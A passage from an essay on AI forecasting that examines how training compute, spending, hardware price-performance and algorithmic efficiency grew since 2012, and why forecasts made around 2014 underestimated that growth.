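The forecasting method failed most clearly for language. Researchers in 1993 wanted programs that could parse, translate and answer questions, and current models do these things well enough that a date in the 2090s is no longer credible. If language had covered 20 percent of the distance by 2013 and reached human level by 2026, its pace would have risen about sixfold, or eighteenfold in ten years on Kautz's figure. More probably, both experts overestimated how much separate work remained. They could see a long list of unsolved problems but could not have known that one method would bring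 progress on most of them.

Dollar may have misjudged grasping in the same way, but there is no evidence of that yet. He was also the first person on Hanson's list to report acceleration, in the field with almost the longest wait. Anyone who considered both his answers in 2014 should have ignored the 1,980-year figure, because a field that is speeding up will take less time than its past pace suggests.

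## Training compute, which the early data left out

Language models beat the experts' expectations partly because companies trained them with far more computation than anyone had used on an AI program in 2012. Nobody could have predicted this from the hardware data alone, which showed how much computing a dollar bought but not how much anyone would spend on training one system. Brain-equivalence forecasts did include a budget, but it was a fixed sum, such as $1,000 or $1 million, for the machine that would run the AI.

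Two formulas connect the early data to what happened later:

training compute = money spent × operations per dollar

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the product of the training budget, the operations bought per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency relative to a starting year, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. If budgets triple in a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations, training compute grows 3.9-fold. If better algorithms also halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute grows 7.8-fold.

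### A record assembled afterwards

Researchers often left out how many operations a training run took, so others had to work it out later. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which dates from 2018, uses two methods. One is to count the arithmetic in a network's design and multiply by the number of training examples. The other starts from the hardware. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. OpenAI assumed that the cards ran at a third of their top speed on average:

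2 cards × 1.58 trillion operations a second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

Counting the arithmetic operations gives nearly the same answer, 4.7 × 10¹⁷. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, the computation used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. When OpenAI added older systems, it found that computation had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

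OpenAI's first analysis covered only 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time.

| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling took | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| 2010–2022, most systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
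| Late 2015–2022, unusually large systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the rate at which computing got cheaper, so ignoring spending made little difference to forecasts. After 2010, training compute grew much faster. The choice of 2010 as the dividing year is a matter of judgement, but starting the second period in 2012 instead barely changes the result.

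Sevilla and colleagues also got a fast rate, a doubling every 3.7 months, when they fitted one line to their own data for roughly the years OpenAI had studied. They think OpenAI mixed ordinary research systems with a new class of very large ones from companies, which began at about a hundred times as much computation. The fast trend did stop soon afterwards. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. But Sevilla and colleagues picked out the "unusually large" systems by eye and then chose a threshold to match, so the last row of the table is the least secure.

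Epoch AI later replaced that threshold with a simpler rule, tracking systems that were among the ten largest when they came out. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to 4.2-fold after about 2018. Including two game-playing programs, AlphaGo Zero and one other version of AlphaGo, lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year for leading language models since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold.

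### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Price-performance explains only a small part of this growth. At Epoch's 2022 rate for GPUs, a dollar bought about 1.3 times as many operations each year, and Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gives the same figure. Dividing it out leaves

5 / 1.3 ≈ 3.8

as the yearly growth from everything else, including larger budgets, longer runs, shorter number formats and better use of the chips. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware supplied about 16 percent of the growth.

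Higher spending accounts for most of the factor of 3.8. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. Combined with hardware that improves 1.3-fold a year, this explains about 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute and leaves a factor of only 1.1 for other causes. Part of that factor probably comes from shorter number formats and the specialized circuits in AI chips. Epoch's 2022 rate excludes both because it covers only 32-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* counts them as additional gains.

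Using the newer hardware figure, 1.49-fold a year for the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, raises hardware's share to about a quarter and lowers the remainder to 3.4-fold a year. That is slightly less than the estimated growth in cost alone. It should be more, because the remainder also includes gains from shorter numbers and better use of chips. The estimates cover different years, though, and each is uncertain by more than the discrepancy.

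The cost figures are themselves reconstructions. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) covers 276 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023 and records the type and number of chips, the length of the training run and how fully the chips were used.

Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 by physical causes.

| Cause | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
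| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

These three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly for the same systems, because Epoch doesn't know all three for every system. Better use of each chip may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, but Epoch had data on this for only 22 models.

This table can't simply replace the split by money. Its last row measures speed without regard to price, and a chip that is 1.41 times as fast may also cost more. The table lists longer runs as a separate cause, but they also raise the cost of training, since a developer can't use its chips for anything else during a six-month run.

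### Can spending keep growing?

In 2018 it was unclear whether budgets could keep up with the growth in training compute. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. A $5 million purchase that grows tenfold every year passes $1 trillion in a little over five years. In a guest post for AI Impacts that July, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing at the rate OpenAI had reported would quickly become unaffordable. He was right about that rate, but training compute kept growing, with about half as many doublings a year.

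Companies made up the difference by spending on a scale that few people had expected. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million to train and GPT-3 cost $4.6 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. This includes computing for research and for serving customers. Records of training compute count only the final run, so they leave out experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

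Two of the sources of growth have foreseeable limits. One is the length of training runs, which has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods and still finish first. On current trends, leading models will reach that limit around 2027. Developers could then add chips faster to compensate.

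The other limit is the supply of chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so leading companies can keep expanding at their current rate only by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI expects this to work for a few more years at most. After that, faster growth would require the whole industry to build faster, and it already invests close to $1 trillion a year.

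### How much less computation the same result needs

Grace's machine learning data recorded accuracy, but not how much computation each result took. In the 2020 OpenAI study that Cotra relied on, Hernandez and Brown instead chose a fixed accuracy and looked for the smallest training run that reached it.

| Result to match | Fall in computation | Time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 44-fold | 7 years | 1.7-fold |
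| A 2014 system for translating English into French | 61-fold | 3 years | 3.9-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 8-fold |
| OpenAI Five's strength at the video game Dota 2 | 5-fold | 3 months | 625-fold |

Nobody could sustain the rate in the last row. The first program to do something new usually uses more computation than it needs, and its developers can remove much of the excess within months. OpenAI described this as a two-stage pattern in which a new ability takes a great deal of computation at first and much less to reproduce later. Measuring from just after a breakthrough therefore gives a higher rate than measuring over seven years.

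Even the slowest rate in the table was faster than hardware progress. Over the same seven years, GPUs improving at Epoch's 2022 rate would have become about seven times more cost-effective. The 44-fold gain from algorithms is almost twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so Grace's estimate that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware was too low for image recognition. The 44-fold figure also excludes any gain from AlexNet itself, because it uses AlexNet as the starting point.

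Gains have since been larger for language models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps their prices near cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from algorithms.

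That matches the rate in Epoch's figures for 2020 to 2025, but the agreement may be partly luck. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a finished model, whereas training compute is the computation used to make one. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, for example by training a small model for longer.

### Why the efficiency estimates disagree

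Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites a study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu in which the time for the required computation to halve varied tenfold, depending on the accuracy required. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread on a test of advanced science questions, where the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

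Erdil and Besiroglu tried to avoid choosing a target by fitting one formula to results at many levels of accuracy. This method needs a lot of good data, which rarely exist, and the formula is only an approximation. Their estimate has a wide margin of error, as does the estimate in the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

Estimates of progress can also depend on the direction of the comparison. One can measure how much less computation a 2024 method needs to match a 2020 result, or how much more a 2020 method would need to match a 2024 result. The two estimates agree only if the new method has the same advantage at every scale. The chess programs described earlier show that it may not, since an old program couldn't make good use of a modern computer.

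A small calculation shows how an advantage can grow with scale. Suppose that whatever a new method achieves with C operations, the old one needs C^1.1 operations to match. The new method is then more efficient by a factor of

C^1.1 / C = C^0.1

The factor is 63 at 10¹⁸ operations, about twice AlexNet's total, and 251 at 10²⁴ operations. Measured efficiency would therefore quadruple without any further invention, just because the training run was larger.

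If real methods behave like this, algorithms and budgets don't make separate contributions that can be multiplied. Part of the algorithmic gain would disappear if spending stopped growing, and a small laboratory would get less from the same ideas than a large one. Prices have fallen faster for better models, which is consistent with this, but Gundlach and colleagues suggest other causes, such as training small models to imitate large ones. The most direct test would be to measure how much the direction of the comparison matters, but according to the essay on definitions, there is little reliable experimental evidence on this. Efficiency gains probably depend on scale to some extent, but these studies don't show how much.

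With that reservation, the rates can be put together. The table uses the older hardware figure and threefold algorithmic progress.

| Source | Growth per year | Growth over ten years at that rate | Share of effective compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.3-fold | 14-fold | 10% |
| Budgets, longer runs, shorter numbers, better use | 3.8-fold | 630,000-fold | 49% |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 41% |

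Price-performance, the quantity forecasters before 2015 charted most carefully, accounts for about a tenth of the growth, or about 15 percent with the newer hardware figure. The three factors imply that effective compute grew almost 15-fold a year, faster than the 10.7-fold in Crox's assessment of Cotra's forecast. If algorithmic progress is held at the same threefold rate, Crox's 10.7-fold figure implies that training compute grew only about 3.6-fold a year.

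### What a forecaster in 2014 could have known

xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is the largest training run for which Epoch lists an estimate. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a billion times as many as AlexNet took 13 years earlier. The next table starts from AlexNet and extends several trends over those 13 years.

| Trend extended from 2012 | Growth in 13 years | Operations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU price-performance, Epoch's 2022 rate | 39-fold | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
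| Training compute before 2010 | 160-fold | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Older price-performance trend, tenfold every 4 years | 1,800-fold | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Training compute, 2010–2022 | 170-million-fold | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| OpenAI's 2018 rate | 65-trillion-fold | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Actual | 1-billion-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Hardware trends underpredict the growth in training compute from AlexNet to Grok 4 by a factor of more than 500,000. The comparison overstates the gap a little, because AlexNet was an ordinary research project for its time and Grok 4 was exceptionally large.

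A forecaster in 2014 had several reasons to expect spending to rise. Researchers had argued for training on GPUs as early as 2005, and by 2012 four leading speech laboratories broadly agreed that deep neural networks would bring major advances. Most results from 2012 to 2014 still used only one to eight GPUs. Any large technology company could have bought a hundred times as many, so budgets could grow a great deal if the results justified it.

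There were also signs that investment would grow. In his 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser gave a "Sputnik moment" as his example of "a tipping point in development incentives". In his 2016 review, he thought one could argue that AI had been reaching such a point just as he wrote the essay. He cited Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who had observed that several uses of AI had become good enough to sell. Once that happens, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts investment that leads to further improvements. Russell thought that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

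One argument that nobody could have foreseen the change is that Muehlhauser had claimed so little. His tipping point was one of eight possible disruptions, and he gave it no date or probability. He was also thinking of a race between governments, while the investment Russell described came from companies with products to sell.

The available history would also have misled forecasters. OpenAI later found that several earlier booms and busts in AI funding had had little effect on how much computation researchers used for training. The same data, compiled in 2014, would have shown training compute doubling about every two years for half a century, followed by a few recent points above that trend. But nobody seems to have compiled it then. The earliest study of training compute that Sevilla and colleagues discuss is OpenAI's, from 2018.

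Larger training runs also had limited value between 2014 and 2016, according to OpenAI, because dividing the training data among more and more chips brought diminishing returns. Researchers later found ways to use many more chips at once. The studies that Sevilla and colleagues cite as evidence that larger models perform better all date from 2017 or later, so a company that spent a thousand times more on a training run in 2014 could not have been confident of getting a much better model.

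People who had the data still disagreed about what it meant. After OpenAI published its analysis, AI Impacts warned against taking it as a sign that dramatically more capable systems would come soon, citing drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while progress has stayed steady. As late as 2022, Lohn and Musser thought growth in training compute might already have begun to slow. The growth rate became easier to predict once it had lasted for some years. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold or 6.9-fold a year, depending on which systems it counted. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ operations for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, is within that range.

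On balance, forecasters in 2014 could have foreseen the direction of the change but not its size. Their avoidable mistake was to leave spending out of the calculation or hold it fixed. Suppose a forecaster had assumed that a company would run 1,000 GPUs for three months, whereas AlexNet used two GPUs for less than a week. That alone would be about 8,000 times as much computation as AlexNet used. Combined with the older hardware trend, it would have given a forecast of about 7 × 10²⁴ operations for 2025, which is about 70 times too low. Without the larger budget, the same hardware trend gives a forecast that is too low by a factor of more than half a million.
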